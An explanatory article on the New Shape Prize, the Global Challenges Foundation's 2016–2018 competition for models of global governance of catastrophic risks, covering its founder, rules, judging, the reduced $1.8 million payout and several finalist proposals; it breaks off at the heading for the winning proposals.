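# The New Shape Prize and philanthropic efforts to redesign global governance for catastrophic risk

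## What was the New Shape Prize a response to?

The New Shape Prize was an international competition for plans to redesign global governance, meaning the institutions, rules and practices that states and others use to make decisions on cross-border problems without a world government. The Global Challenges Foundation, a philanthropy in Stockholm, opened the competition in November 2016. It offered $5 million for new models of international decision-making that could handle the gravest risks to humanity, and anyone could enter. Arthur Lyon Dahl's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*, an account by one of the winners, reports 2,702 entries from 122 countries. In May 2018 the foundation awarded $600,000 to each of three winning proposals, $1.8 million in all.

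In its launch announcement, *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016), the Global Challenges Foundation argued that the system of global governance developed since the Second World War could no longer deal with risks that cross borders and can strike people anywhere. The foundation wanted a structure through which the world could make and carry out decisions on issues such as climate change and disarmament, rather than plans for tackling each issue. This diagnosis was largely the work of one man, who had reached it well before he had a foundation to promote it.

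### The founder and his money

László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022) came from Budapest and began studying law after the Second World War. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he soon switched to art, the least politically sensitive subject at the time, and then became a professional illusionist. He fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising, arriving with nothing, and performed magic in refugee camps. He later attended business school and took a job in the finance department of Swedish Shell. In the mid-1960s he put 6,000 kronor into shares, and in 1971 he left Shell to trade full-time.

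He looked for undervalued companies with little risk in them, and for each one he worked out both an optimistic and a pessimistic long-term forecast of its dividends. Business Insider Nordic, in an article that An-Najah National University (2017) reprinted, credited him with an average return of 30 per cent a year over 45 years. At that rate 6,000 kronor grows to about 800 million, which is not far from the fortune of one billion kronor that the Swedish press reported in 2013. (Headlines in English called him a billionaire. He was one in kronor; in dollars he had well under 200 million.)

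In 2012 he gave 500 million kronor, roughly half of his fortune, to create the foundation. The gift was worth close to $75 million at the time, though Business Insider Nordic put it at $50 million, which is about right at the late 2016 exchange rate. The $5 million prize fund, some 46 million kronor when the competition opened, was about a tenth of the founding gift, a large amount for an organisation of this size to risk on a single project.

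Szombatfalvy had stopped actively managing his shares at about sixty, and he spent much of his later life applying an investor's habits to politics. An investor who ignores a small chance of losing everything will eventually lose everything, and he thought governments were making the same mistake by giving too little weight to unlikely but enormous disasters. For example, a hypothetical event with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 750 million people would cause 7.5 million deaths on average, and no government would leave 7.5 million certain deaths off its agenda. In the English edition of his book *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, Szombatfalvy (2010) complained that the main factors behind the risks were missing from both politics and public discussion.

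He concluded that the institutions were at fault. The Lifeboat Foundation's *A Swedish Billionaire Will Award $5 Million For Reimagining Global Governance* quotes his open letter for the launch, in which he wrote that the international system, including the United Nations, dated from "another era" and was "no longer fit for purpose". Each state could still decide for itself on matters that affected all of them. He compared pursuing a nationalist agenda at the global level to trusting a municipal boss to run a whole country. In the interview that Business Insider Nordic reported, he said that politicians could not agree on the measures that climate change required, still less on how to divide the costs among countries or on what they owed to later generations.

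### Why states that would all gain may still fail to act

Governments can fail to agree on something that would benefit all of them. Suppose ten countries of equal size must each decide whether to cut their emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it $4 billion and saves each of the ten, including that country, $1 billion in damage. If all ten cut, each pays $4 billion and saves $10 billion, leaving it $6 billion better off than if none did.

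A cut costs the government that makes it 4 and brings it 1, leaving it 3 worse off than if it had not cut, however many of the others do. If the other nine cut, it gains 9 by staying out and only 6 by joining in. So ten governments, each reasoning correctly about its own interest, end up with nothing when they could have had 6 apiece. In general, with *n* countries, a cost *c* to each country that acts and a benefit *b* to every country from each one that acts, the trap exists whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, because a country then loses by acting alone even though every country would gain if they all acted.

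If the ten governments instead vote on a single rule that binds them all, each compares 6 with zero and votes in favour. This is why binding decisions are attractive, and it explains why Szombatfalvy cared more about how decisions are made than about any particular policy. The Lifeboat Foundation describes the competition as a search for a model that would let nations make long-term decisions that bind them all and are in the interest of everyone affected, including future generations.

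The example leaves out two of the difficulties he complained of. Real countries differ in what they stand to lose, so even governments that want a common rule will quarrel over how much each should pay. And much of the benefit of a cut goes to people not yet born, who cannot vote, which makes *b* look smaller to a minister who faces an election in two years. Mats Andersson, a former head of Sweden's largest pension fund who ran the foundation at the time, made this second point in *Want to solve global crises?*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news report on the launch. He said governments were passing costs on to their grandchildren by continuing to subsidise fossil fuels and resist a price on carbon. According to the same report, the Paris climate agreement, which more than 190 countries had reached the year before, aimed to keep warming well below 2°C. But it relied on voluntary pledges,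 which together left the world heading for at least 2.9°C.

Another problem remains even with a vote, because a state must first consent to the binding rule and can refuse if it expects to do better outside it.

Szombatfalvy's own examples at the launch give some reason to doubt the claim that the post-1945 system had failed. To show what human ingenuity could do, he cited the eradication of diseases and the stabilising of the hole in the ozone layer, but institutions that he thought obsolete had a large part in both. The World Health Organization led the campaign that ended smallpox, and governments protected the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which they negotiated under the UN. The protocol worked partly because substitutes for the harmful chemicals were affordable (a low *c* in the example), and partly because its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries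 that stayed out. So the existing system can escape the trap when conditions are favourable. The foundation's premise is more convincing for problems like climate change, where action is expensive and the burden falls unevenly.

Rob Bailey, who directed research on energy and the environment at Chatham House, a think tank in London, raised a different objection in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's report. He said it was probably too late for grand plans on climate change, even if politics had allowed them, because within two years the world would have enough power plants to take warming past 2°C if they ran for their full lifetimes. He thought new ideas could still help police the Paris pledges, but saw more room for grand designs in dealing with the consequences of warming, such as food shortages and migration, before they became severe from about 2030. His objection applies less to nuclear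 weapons, which have no comparable deadline, but it does apply to climate change, the risk that Szombatfalvy and Andersson talked about most.

### Which risks the prize named

The foundation was concerned with what it called global catastrophic risks, which Dahl reports it defined as risks that could threaten the existence of at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 750 million people in 2016. According to a HuffPost article on a report that the foundation helped to publish that year, the influenza of 1918 killed as many as one person in twenty, which is below that threshold, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed closer to one in six.

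The text of the call, which survives in Fundit's *New Shape Prize*, an entry in a French directory of research funding, names the following:

- climate change
- other environmental damage on a large scale
- violent conflict, with the use of nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction counted in
- extreme poverty
- rapid population growth

Some items on this list fit the definition better than others. A nuclear war could clearly kill a tenth of humanity, but extreme poverty and population growth are lasting conditions, and their place on the list depends on how they worsen the other dangers. The call uses the looser phrase "interlinked risks and problems", and Dahl also describes the five as interdependent. This interdependence mattered to the design of the competition. If the problems worsen one another, a separate treaty for each will miss the links between them, which strengthens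 the case for a single decision-making structure that covers them all.

Artificial intelligence (AI) was not on the list, although the foundation already knew of the danger. In February 2015, less than two years before the launch, it had published *12 Risks with infinite impact*, in which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong (2015) treated AI as one of twelve threats. Pamlin worked for the foundation, and Armstrong was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report also listed synthetic biology, nanotechnology, asteroid impacts and pandemics, none of which the call mentioned either. Another of the twelve was bad global governance in the future, a danger that a new world authority could itself create.

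The prize most likely followed its founder's own priorities. His book, first published in Swedish in 2009, dealt with four "mega-problems", namely environmental damage, climate change, weapons of mass destruction and extreme poverty. These four and population growth make up the list in the call. The Global Challenges Foundation's executive summary, *12 Risks with infinite impact*, describes the foundation's main concerns in nearly the same terms, even though it accompanies a catalogue of twelve risks.

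Entrants could raise AI on their own initiative, and some did. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library*, an online collection of awarded and shortlisted entries, includes a proposal for a World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks. One of the three winners proposed using AI to aid public deliberation, rather than a way to govern AI. The foundation itself turned to AI later. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) has a chapter on AI, and, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025), its December 2025 risk report covers AI in military decision-making.

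### Why the foundation chose a prize

Szombatfalvy had half a billion kronor and a firm view of the problem, and he could have given a university a grant to draw up a plan. With a grant, the funder chooses who will do the work, pays for it as it proceeds, and bears the loss if nothing useful results. An award such as the Nobel Prize honours work that people have already done for their own reasons. A sponsor announces an inducement prize in advance, to reward future work that meets a stated goal. Whoever meets the goal collects the money, and the losers bear their own costs.

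Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, places the New Shape Prize in a long tradition of prize competitions. His *Rise of the Prize* goes back to the British Longitude Act of 1714, which offered rewards for better ways of finding a ship's longitude, and to the 12,000 francs that Napoleon promised in 1795 for a better method of preserving food. The modern model is the Ansari XPRIZE of 1996, which offered $10 million to the first privately financed team to send a crewed, reusable spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million in total before one of them won in 2004. One obvious reason for sponsors to like prizes is that competitors can together spend ten times the prize money.

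But the XPRIZE tested whether a craft could reach 100 kilometres twice, which left little to opinion. Nobody can run such a test on a redesigned United Nations. The New Shape Prize was an ideas contest, an inducement prize in which judges choose among written proposals with no working result to measure. Evanoff calls it an essay contest and warns that judging of this kind is bound to be subjective. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* recommends prizes partly because they reward success instead of paying for untested solutions, but the foundation paid for untested solutions in the New Shape Prize.

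The foundation gave several reasons for its choice, most often the need to search widely. "We don't have any preconceived views," Andersson told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, adding that they had to "look in every corner, turn every stone". In its launch announcement the foundation spoke of reaching visionary thinkers in universities, government, civil society, business, technology and law, with the help of partner institutions on several continents. The need for a wide search is the standard argument for open competitions. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Prize Philanthropy* (2021) recommends them as a way to find new ideas and new people, including people a funder would not have thought to ask. The *Guide to Challenge Prizes* adds the condition that the sponsor should be clear about the problem and unsure where the best solution will come from. The foundation was certainly unsure where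 to look, but it is harder to say whether "a better decision-making system for the world community", as Szombatfalvy put it, is a clear enough problem.

He also had a more personal reason. He argued that human ingenuity had reduced poverty and beaten diseases, and could do as much for the world's institutions if somebody directed it. The comparison assumes that good designs were in short supply. If states already had workable designs but declined to adopt them because of the incentives in the ten-country example, more ingenuity in design would not have been enough to persuade them.

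The foundation seems to have seen part of this difficulty, since it wanted the competition to produce more than documents. It hoped to start an urgent debate "at the highest levels" about how the world manages its risks. It also promised to promote the winning ideas, help promising entrants develop theirs, and support the winners "ultimately towards implementation", in the words of the call. The debate was the easiest of these aims to achieve, because a $5 million competition could attract attention even if no government adopted any of the resulting proposals.

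## How did the competition work, and how did $5 million become $1.8 million?

Individuals, groups, universities, companies and associations anywhere in the world could enter, as long as each entry named one contact person. Under the rules, which Fundit reproduces, entrants could write in any of the six official UN languages: English, Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Arabic or French. They could also submit more than one proposal, so the 2,702 entries may have come from fewer entrants.

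An entry could run to 9,250 words. AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017*, a notice for would-be entrants, lists maximums of 1,000 words for an abstract, 5,500 for a description of the model and 2,750 for an argument that the model met the judges' criteria. The abstract had to cover, among other things, the proposed institutions, the limits of their powers, how decisions would move through them and how their leaders would be chosen.

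### What the rules asked for

The rules set seven criteria:

1. Core values. Decisions must serve the good of all humankind and respect the equal value of all human beings, so a system that only struck bargains between national interests would fall short.
2. Decision-making capacity. The system must normally be able to decide before delay makes the problem unmanageable.
3. Effectiveness. It must have some means of getting its decisions carried out.
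4. Resources and financing. It needs enough people and money, and it must raise the money fairly.
5. General security. It must stop disputes from growing into wars, protect nations and ethnic groups from outside attack, and help them to settle internal disputes fairly. This is roughly the job that the UN's founders gave to the Security Council.
6. Flexibility. It must allow people to revise its structure and its parts.
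7. Accountability and transparency. Decision-makers must answer for what they do. Some mechanism must be able to annul decisions that go beyond the system's mandate, and to step in when officials fail to do their jobs.

Entrants could not fully satisfy all seven criteria. Under the rules, judges would consider how well each proposal managed the trade-offs, but the criteria had no weights. The clearest conflict is between speed and control. Suppose a measure needs the consent of several independent parties, each of which accepts nine measures out of ten. It would pass 90 per cent of the time with one party, 59 per cent with five (0.9⁵) and 21 per cent with fifteen. Each additional check makes abuse less likely but deadlock more likely. In WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017), Abhijit Banerjee, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had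 no part in the competition, complained that so many countries could veto proposals at the UN that even a mildly unpopular one was likely to stall.

The task description also included a requirement that was not among the criteria: the world had to be able to adopt the model within the foreseeable future. This meant that major states, the wider international community and a good part of the public had to find it acceptable. *The Right Question to Save the World?*, Robert Whitfield's post for the One World Trust, quotes the rest of the clause, which excluded models that depended on slow and controversial changes inside individual states, such as every state becoming a democracy. Whitfield thought this made the question realistic without being too prescriptive. He was less happy with the foundation's list of dangers, into which he could fit only five of the 23 existential risks that the philosopher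 Nick Bostrom had listed in 2002.

The acceptability requirement addressed state consent, but the format did little to make entrants deal with it. They had 2,750 words to argue for their models, just under 400 for each of the seven criteria, and no section required them to explain why a major state would agree. The rules said only that judges would also consider good ideas for putting the model into practice. An entry could therefore do well by describing a system that would work once it existed. According to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, one of the three winners proposed a directly elected UN General Assembly and a standing UN army. It is hard to imagine the United States, China or Russia accepting either in the foreseeable future, so the jury probably did not apply the acceptability requirement strictly.

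### From 2,702 entries to 14

The Global Challenges Foundation (2016) set a closing date of 24 May 2017 in its press release of 29 November 2016 and promised the awards for November 2017. Entrants had to register by 15 February. UNPA Campaign's *Prize competition for innovative models of global governance* (2017) still gave these dates on 6 February, but by 19 March WNYC was reporting that registration would stay open until 31 March and that proposals were due on 30 September. The foundation must therefore have extended the closing date by four months between those two notices. None of these notices gives a reason. The awards were delayed by six months, to May 2018.

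The selection also departed from the plan. Under the rules, a panel of academics would assess every complete entry and send a long list to an international jury, which would draw up its own short list. But according to Dahl's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*, regional panels went through all the entries, a global panel picked the semi-finalists, and the jury received 14 finalists. The jurors therefore had much less to choose from than the rules had led entrants to expect.

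Accounts differ on the number of semi-finalists. Dahl puts it at about a hundred and Democracy Without Borders at around 60. The online library of the Global Challenges Foundation holds 64 different proposals, leaving out repeated titles and counting all 14 finalists. That would seem to support the lower figure, and Dahl himself reports the foundation's executive director, Carin Ism, as saying that the library contained all the semi-finalists. But Democracy Without Borders describes the collection as a curated selection, in which case there could have been a hundred semi-finalists, with the foundation publishing only some of them. The odds at each stage depend on which figure is right:

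| Stage | If 60 semi-finalists | If 100 semi-finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to semi-final | 1 in 45 | 1 in 27 |
| Semi-final to final | 1 in 4.3 | 1 in 7.1 |
| Final to award | 1 in 4.7 | 1 in 4.7 |
| Entry to award | 1 in 901 | 1 in 901 |

On either figure, the early panels eliminated more than 96 per cent of the entries, and they had by far the most to read. If all 2,702 entries had used their full allowance of 9,250 words, the total would have been just under 25 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would have needed about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read them, and a second opinion on every entry would have doubled that. The abstracts alone would have taken about 180 hours. The 14 finalists' proposals came to 130,000 words at most, which a juror could read in nine hours. So proposals probably received the least attention at the stage that eliminated most of them,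 and a good but unusual idea with a weak abstract would have been easy to miss.

The field also narrowed geographically. Entries came from 122 countries, but *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* lists 14 finalist teams, and the first-named member of each worked in Europe or North America. Six of those 14 people had a link to the United Kingdom. Nobody on the list belonged to an institution in Africa or Asia. Europeans and North Americans may have submitted most of the entries, so this doesn't necessarily mean the panels were biased, and the published totals are not broken down by region. Still, a conventional search for grant recipients could have reached most of the finalists.

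### The jury and the Forum

Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance at the University of Massachusetts Boston, chaired the final jury. Her university's blog, in McCormack Speaks' *Professor Maria Ivanova Served as Chair of Jury*, gives it nine members, but Dahl names only eight. Besides Ivanova, they were:

- Anote Tong, a former president of Kiribati
- Susan Avery, a former head of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States
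- Julia Marton-Lefèvre, a former head of the International Union for Conservation of Nature
- Jacques Marcovitch, a professor of environmental management at the University of São Paulo
- Folke Tersman, a philosopher at Uppsala
- Wanjira Mathai, of the Wangari Maathai Institute in Kenya
- Reshma Anand, the founder of an Indian foundation

Several of the eight knew environmental institutions well. None came from China or Russia, either of which can block any amendment to the UN Charter, and none had a career in arms control, although weapons of mass destruction were among the prize's named risks.

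WNYC reported in March that the foundation had yet to name the judges, so entrants who registered by that month's deadline did not know who would judge them. Ivanova, who later served on the jury, was already an ambassador for the competition. She told the station that she would like private citizens, non-governmental organisations and businesses to take part in world institutions alongside states. Fourteen months later, one of the three awards went to a proposal to bring businesses, non-governmental organisations and young people's representatives into the UN's decision-making bodies. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because many people who study the UN share her view and she had at least seven colleagues on the jury. But it does show that the criteria left a lot of room for judges' prior opinions, since almost any of the seven could be used to defend or attack such a proposal.

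The foundation held the final round at the New Shape Forum in Stockholm from 27 to 29 May 2018, with more than 200 participants. According to the version of *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* on Dahl's website, each finalist presented and defended a proposal to the jury in private the day before the Forum opened. The finalists then gave short public presentations on the first day and took questions from the jurors.

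The foundation wanted a debate at the highest levels, and senior officials attended the Forum. Michael Møller, who ran the UN's office in Geneva, opened it by saying that seventy years of global change had left the UN unfit for present challenges, though he also defended its record. Margot Wallström, the Swedish foreign minister, spoke on the last day. Speakers on a panel about UN reform were more discouraging, recalling that even the moderate proposals of the Commission on Global Governance, an international group that reported in 1995, had led to little change.

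On the second day Johan Rockström, who directed the Stockholm Resilience Centre and sat on the foundation's board, said that the world needed ways of governing catastrophic risks that were operational, legitimate, viable and scalable. Participants then split into three groups to discuss how to make proposals operational, legitimate and viable. One group covered reforming existing institutions, another covered creating new ones, and the third covered governance beyond traditional politics. Their discussions emphasized feasibility more than the competition's own criteria had.

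Mats Andersson announced the winners at a dinner on 29 May. They were Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff, for a plan to rewrite the UN Charter; Natalie Samarasinghe, for the plan to open up UN bodies; and Soushiant Zanganehpour, for a system of public deliberation supported by AI. Dahl writes in *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* that his team's proposal "came in first", but nothing else in the record supports this. Each award was $600,000, and the foundation's library lists the winners without ranking them.

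### The missing $3.2 million

The prize fund was $5 million, according to identical wording on Fundit, AlphaGamma and the listings site fundsforNGOs. The foundation would distribute it "in its entirety" among the short-listed entries at its discretion, with at least $1 million going to "the most distinguished entry or entries". It might also make smaller awards to entries that solved only part of the problem, such as how to compose a particular decision-making body. After the foundation moved the deadline, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Want $5m to save the world?* (2017) still listed the prize as $5 million in announcing an information session for entrants, which Oxford University held on 6 June 2017.

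The three awards came to $1.8 million, or 36 per cent of the $5 million. Whether the foundation kept its promise of at least $1 million depends on how one reads it. WNYC took it to mean that the single best entry would receive that much, and no entry did. But the wording in the rules was "entry or entries", which three equally distinguished entries sharing $1.8 million would satisfy. The promise to pay out the whole fund is harder to reconcile with the result. The foundation could decide how to divide the money among the short-listed entries, but on an ordinary reading it could not hold back almost two-thirds of it. It also had enough finalists to award the full amount, since it could have paid each winner $1 million and each of the other 11 finalists about $180,000.

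There appears to be no public rule or statement that explains the difference. Democracy Without Borders noted at the time, without comment, that the Global Challenges Foundation had originally announced $5 million. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018 Annual Report* (2018) gives the $1.8 million figure in a sentence about the Forum that does not mention the larger one. Dahl calls the competition "the US$ 1.8 million New Shape Prize", but he was writing after the awards, so this does not establish that entrants heard of the lower total beforehand. He also writes that the foundation "decided to award" this amount, which suggests that the jury chose the winners and the foundation set the sum.

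There are at least two plausible explanations. The foundation may have wanted to keep money for the next stage, since it announced at the Forum that it would support working groups to refine the best ideas. Or it may have thought that none of the proposals was good enough to justify the full amount. Either reason would be defensible for a charity, and money spent on developing proposals might well do more good than larger prizes. But the foundation had promised that money to entrants in the competition rules, and they had already finished their work by September 2017.

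The drop from $5 million to $1.8 million reduced the average return for each of the 2,702 entries from about $1,850 to about $670. If a typical entry took 100 hours to write, which seems modest for a proposal of up to 9,250 words, the average fell from $18.50 an hour to less than $7.

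## What kinds of proposals were entered?

The best record of the entries is the foundation's online library of 64 shortlisted proposals. Len Fisher (2018), a Bristol physicist and one of the finalists, writes in *Global challenges* that there were 68 semi-finalists. If he is right, the library is missing only about four of them, and Dahl's estimate of a hundred is too high.

The library contains only the entries the judges kept, and the other 2,638 may have been quite different.

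The Global Challenges Foundation sorted the shortlist into eight subject categories. It listed two proposals twice: "Strategic Foresight and Multi-polar Solutions for Global Governance", and Soushiant Zanganehpour's winning plan for AI-supported deliberation, which appears both among the winners and under science and technology. With each proposal counted once, the library looks like this:

| Category | Entries | Finalists |
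|---|---|---|
| New global governance models | 20 | 4 |
| UN reform | 17 | 1 |
| Community | 7 | 2 |
| Civil society | 4 | 0 |
| Communication | 4 | 1 |
| Economy | 4 | 3 |
| Science and technology | 3 | 1 |
| Trade | 3 | 0 |
| Winners with no subject category | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 64 | 14 |

Both of the winners without a category were plans to change the UN. Counting them, 3 of the 19 UN reform entries became finalists, compared with 3 of the 4 economic proposals. There are too few entries to conclude that the judges preferred economic ideas, but the judges clearly didn't favour UN reform until the last round. Andersson had told WNYC that he would welcome either an adjusted system or a totally new one, and the shortlist has plenty of both.

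### Six ways of changing behaviour

The proposals can be sorted into six rough groups by what would make a government, a company or a citizen act differently, although a title like "Scale Up" or "Five Levers to Move the World" could fit almost any of them. The foundation's own categories don't help much in working out how a proposal is meant to succeed. The foundation puts a plan to attach social conditions to patents under communication, for instance, and one for trading personal data under community.

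- Changing the UN. This is the largest group, with about 20 entries. One entrant wanted to restrict the veto, and another wanted to fund the UN with special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund issues to governments.
- Building a new body. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Building global governance from small components* (2018) summarises a plan for a network of councils, each responsible for a single global, regional or national problem.
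- Clubs of willing states. Only one title announces a club, even though a club is the arrangement that needs the fewest governments to agree.
- Markets and insurance. Entrants proposed insuring countries against catastrophe, sponsoring loans to draw private money into development, and using consumer markets to promote sustainability.
- Cities and citizens' assemblies. The shortlist includes a league of sustainable cities, a municipal congress and a global citizens' assembly. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Governance by Cooperative Communities* (2018) describes an international co-operative of local communities that would run in parallel with existing institutions.
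- Digital platforms. These include schemes for electronic democracy and governance by blockchain, as well as Zanganehpour's winning entry.

Fisher divides the finalists more simply, into those seeking evolution and those seeking revolution, and says most were looking for fairer ways to govern.

The 11 losing finalists varied in background and approach. According to *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*, Adrian Mihălțianu, who proposed the league of cities, was a Romanian journalist and science fiction author. Andrew Goldring, who ran the Permaculture Association in Britain, entered "Emergent Dynamic Governance Ecosystems", and Morya Short, a facilitator and coach, entered "Evolutionary Organisation". Stephan Bettzieche and Katharina Peter, from a German civil society initiative, proposed the co-operative of communities. The loans, patents and tax proposals came from a World Bank consultant (Eduardo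 Pascual Pouteau), an economic analyst (Thomas Höhne-Sparborth) and an IT professional (Aleksandar Ristevski). Of the other four proposals, one relied on insurance, one on a revived UN council, one on a club and one on a blockchain.

### An insurer for countries

Fisher wrote "Insurance-based Global Governance" in a hurry, just before the deadline. He had been working with Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on risks that trigger one another. He worried most about a chain of knock-on effects that could bring down economies, societies and ecosystems together, and he thought the UN's procedures were too slow to deal with it.

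Fisher proposed starting with a pilot of a few countries. They would pay premiums to a new institution, which would insure them against the effects of global catastrophes, give them expert advice and help finance joint projects to reduce the risks. The institution would base its decisions on the principles of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, and would use AI and statistics to monitor the results. Fisher hoped that a purely financial task would keep the institution flexible and independent.

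The premiums could also give countries a reason to reduce their risks. Fisher told insurance executives that existing insurers could charge less to customers who did so. If the new institution did the same, it could solve the problem in the ten-country example, where a cut in emissions costs a country 4 and saves each of the ten 1. An insurer that covered all ten would save 10 in claims from one country's cut. It could take 5 off that country's premium and keep the other 5, leaving the country 1 better off instead of 3 worse off. But this depends on countries joining, since a country that stays out pays no premium and still benefits from everyone else's cuts.

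The weakest step is paying the claims. Suppose 100 countries each face a 1 per cent chance every year of losing $100 billion. If their losses are independent, one country makes a claim in an average year, and annual premiums of $1 billion each cover the average cost. A reserve of $500 billion would be enough in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If the losses instead come from a single catastrophe that hits all 100 countries together, the average cost and the premiums are the same, but the insurer owes $10 trillion at once. If that happens in the tenth year, it will have collected only $1 trillion.

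AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* raises the same difficulty about AI, since conventional insurance suits frequent, largely independent events that do limited harm. Governments often cover losses that private insurers cannot, but in Fisher's plan they are the customers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The advice and discounts might therefore do more good than the payouts. Fisher eventually recommended "insurance-based thinking" inside governing institutions, which doesn't require an insurer.

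He thought the judges rejected his plan partly because they associated insurance with profit, although he had stressed that the institution would not be a profit-making company. He also blamed himself for failing to explain why connections between risks mattered so much. He had only five minutes on stage to make an argument about complex networks, but the foundation should have been receptive, since its own call had described the risks as interlinked.

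### A condominium for the planet

*Planetary Condominium* (Magalhães, Galli and colleagues, 2018) proposed treating the Earth like a block of flats, where people own their own flats but share the foundations, pipes and stairs, and all contribute to the upkeep. States would keep their territory. Under a new convention, they would also jointly own the stable environmental conditions of the Holocene, the period since the last ice age, as a common heritage of humankind.

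The UN's Trusteeship Council would manage this heritage. The council supervised territories on their way to self-government until the 1990s, when none were left and it suspended its work. In the revived council, half the members would represent governments and half would come from civil society, although each government would nominate its own civil society member. The council would elect a scientific commission to monitor each country's use of the environment, and a specialised tribunal would settle disputes.

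Eight quotas would cover carbon dioxide, other greenhouse gases, land, nitrogen, phosphorus, water, aerosols and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each country's share would be proportional to its population. Environmental impacts would count toward the quotas of the country where a product is consumed, so the emissions from making a shirt in Bangladesh for a customer in France would count as French. A country that exceeded a quota would pay an annual fee, and one that stayed below it would receive money at the same rate, which the scientific commission would set. A country could not offset excess carbon emissions by saving water.

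The fees would pay for the system. Magalhães and colleagues also suggested charges on arms exports, airline tickets and foreign exchange, among other things. They gave the council a mandate to "regulate and sanction". But because they thought no sovereign state would accept a purely coercive system, they relied mainly on incentives, such as letting governments earn money from the forests they protected.

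But heavy consumers would have a strong incentive to refuse. If a country's 300 million people each accounted for 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, against a quota of 2 tonnes, it would owe $195 billion a year for carbon alone at $50 a tonne. According to the proposal, maintaining the Earth's stability would probably cost less than letting it deteriorate. That may well be true for the world as a whole, but the ten-country example shows why it may not persuade a government that would have to pay.

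Their proposal would also require amending the UN Charter, although they chose the Trusteeship Council partly because reviving it would not require a new Charter. The Charter specifies who sits on the council and limits its work to trust territories, so the civil society seats and the new mandate would need an amendment. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify it. They also cited an article of the Charter that gives the Security Council authority over "strategic areas", which they took to include global catastrophic risks. In the Charter, a strategic area is part or all of a trust territory, like the Pacific islands that the United States administered after the Second World War.

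One smaller part of the plan, an 11-member committee to advise the Security Council on global catastrophic risks, would be much easier to adopt because the Security Council can create such bodies without an amendment. Five of the seats were meant for members of the revived Trusteeship Council and its scientific commission, so without those bodies the Security Council would have to fill them some other way. According to Common Home of Humanity's *Global Challenges Foundation*, the foundation chose the team as one of five groups for its follow-up programme, so it evidently saw promise in the work.

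### A club of states

Luca Rade, a student at Princeton, reached the final with "A Club-Based Model of Global Governance". *Welcome to the post-leader world*, in The Business Standard, sets out the basic logic that clubs share, though their terms differ. States join voluntarily to obtain a benefit and accept conditions in return, and members can withhold the benefit from anyone who breaks the rules. The members therefore make the decisions and carry the burdens themselves. Governments that want to act can start without waiting for the rest.

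The hard part is finding a benefit that outsiders want enough. In the ten-country example, joining means cutting emissions at a net cost of 3, so the club has to offer something else, worth more than 3, that it can deny to outsiders. (In the general case, the benefit must exceed *c* − *b*.)

One possible incentive for joining is access to the members' markets, which becomes more attractive as the club grows. If each member's market is worth 0.6 to an outsider, five members can offer 3, which is not quite enough to persuade it to join. Six can offer 3.6, which is enough, so a seventh country joins and the offer to the eighth rises to 4.2. The club will therefore keep growing once it has six members, but it may never reach six if it starts with three or four.

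The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions give some support to this reasoning. Fisher writes that they made it very tough for smaller countries to stay out once the big ones had agreed to cooperate. Large countries are harder to pressure. Probably no trade benefit would persuade a nuclear power to give up its weapons, so the method is weakest against one of the gravest dangers on the foundation's list.

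### Governance by blockchain

John R. Bowley, an American attorney, called his entry "A (Simplified) Blockchain Approach to Non-Coercive, Decentralized Global Governance". A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers so that no single participant can secretly alter it. It can also run simple programs that hold money and release it when the ledger records that someone has met a condition.

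In a basic scheme of this type, which may differ in detail from Bowley's, ten governments would agree on the rules in advance and each deposit $5 billion. The program would return a government's deposit once the ledger recorded that it had cut its emissions. In the ten-country example, cutting has a net cost of $3 billion, which is less than the $5 billion deposit, so each government would do better to cut. Nobody would need to collect a fine, because the governments would already have put up the money.

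The weak point is that the ledger's computer network cannot detect by itself whether a power station has closed or a government has dismantled a warhead. Some person or agency has to report it, and whoever does so gains much of the central authority that a decentralised system is supposed to avoid. Governments would also have to agree to hand over the deposits, and those least willing to cut their emissions would be the least likely to agree.

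### The agency for dangerous technologies

The shortlisted entry whose title most directly concerns technological risk did not reach the final. The Global Challenges Foundation's *World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks* (2018) describes the proposed agency, WAATER, in two sentences. It would be a new intergovernmental organisation or a UN body, and would "analyse, research, monitor and manage" global and existential risks and the new technologies related to them.

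AI would presumably fall within its remit as one of those technologies, but the summary does not mention AI or propose rules for it, such as licences for developers or inspections of their laboratories. Fisher was more specific about AI but, like Zanganehpour, wanted to use it as a tool for governing.

The agency's four tasks would require very different amounts of power. Analysis and research need mainly money and staff, and the UN General Assembly could create a body for them by a vote, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972. To monitor a technology properly, the agency would need access to laboratories, many of them private. To manage one, it might have to stop a company or government from doing what it wanted. States would probably have to grant that power by treaty, and the countries with the most advanced laboratories would have the most to lose by signing.

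## What did the three winning proposals say?

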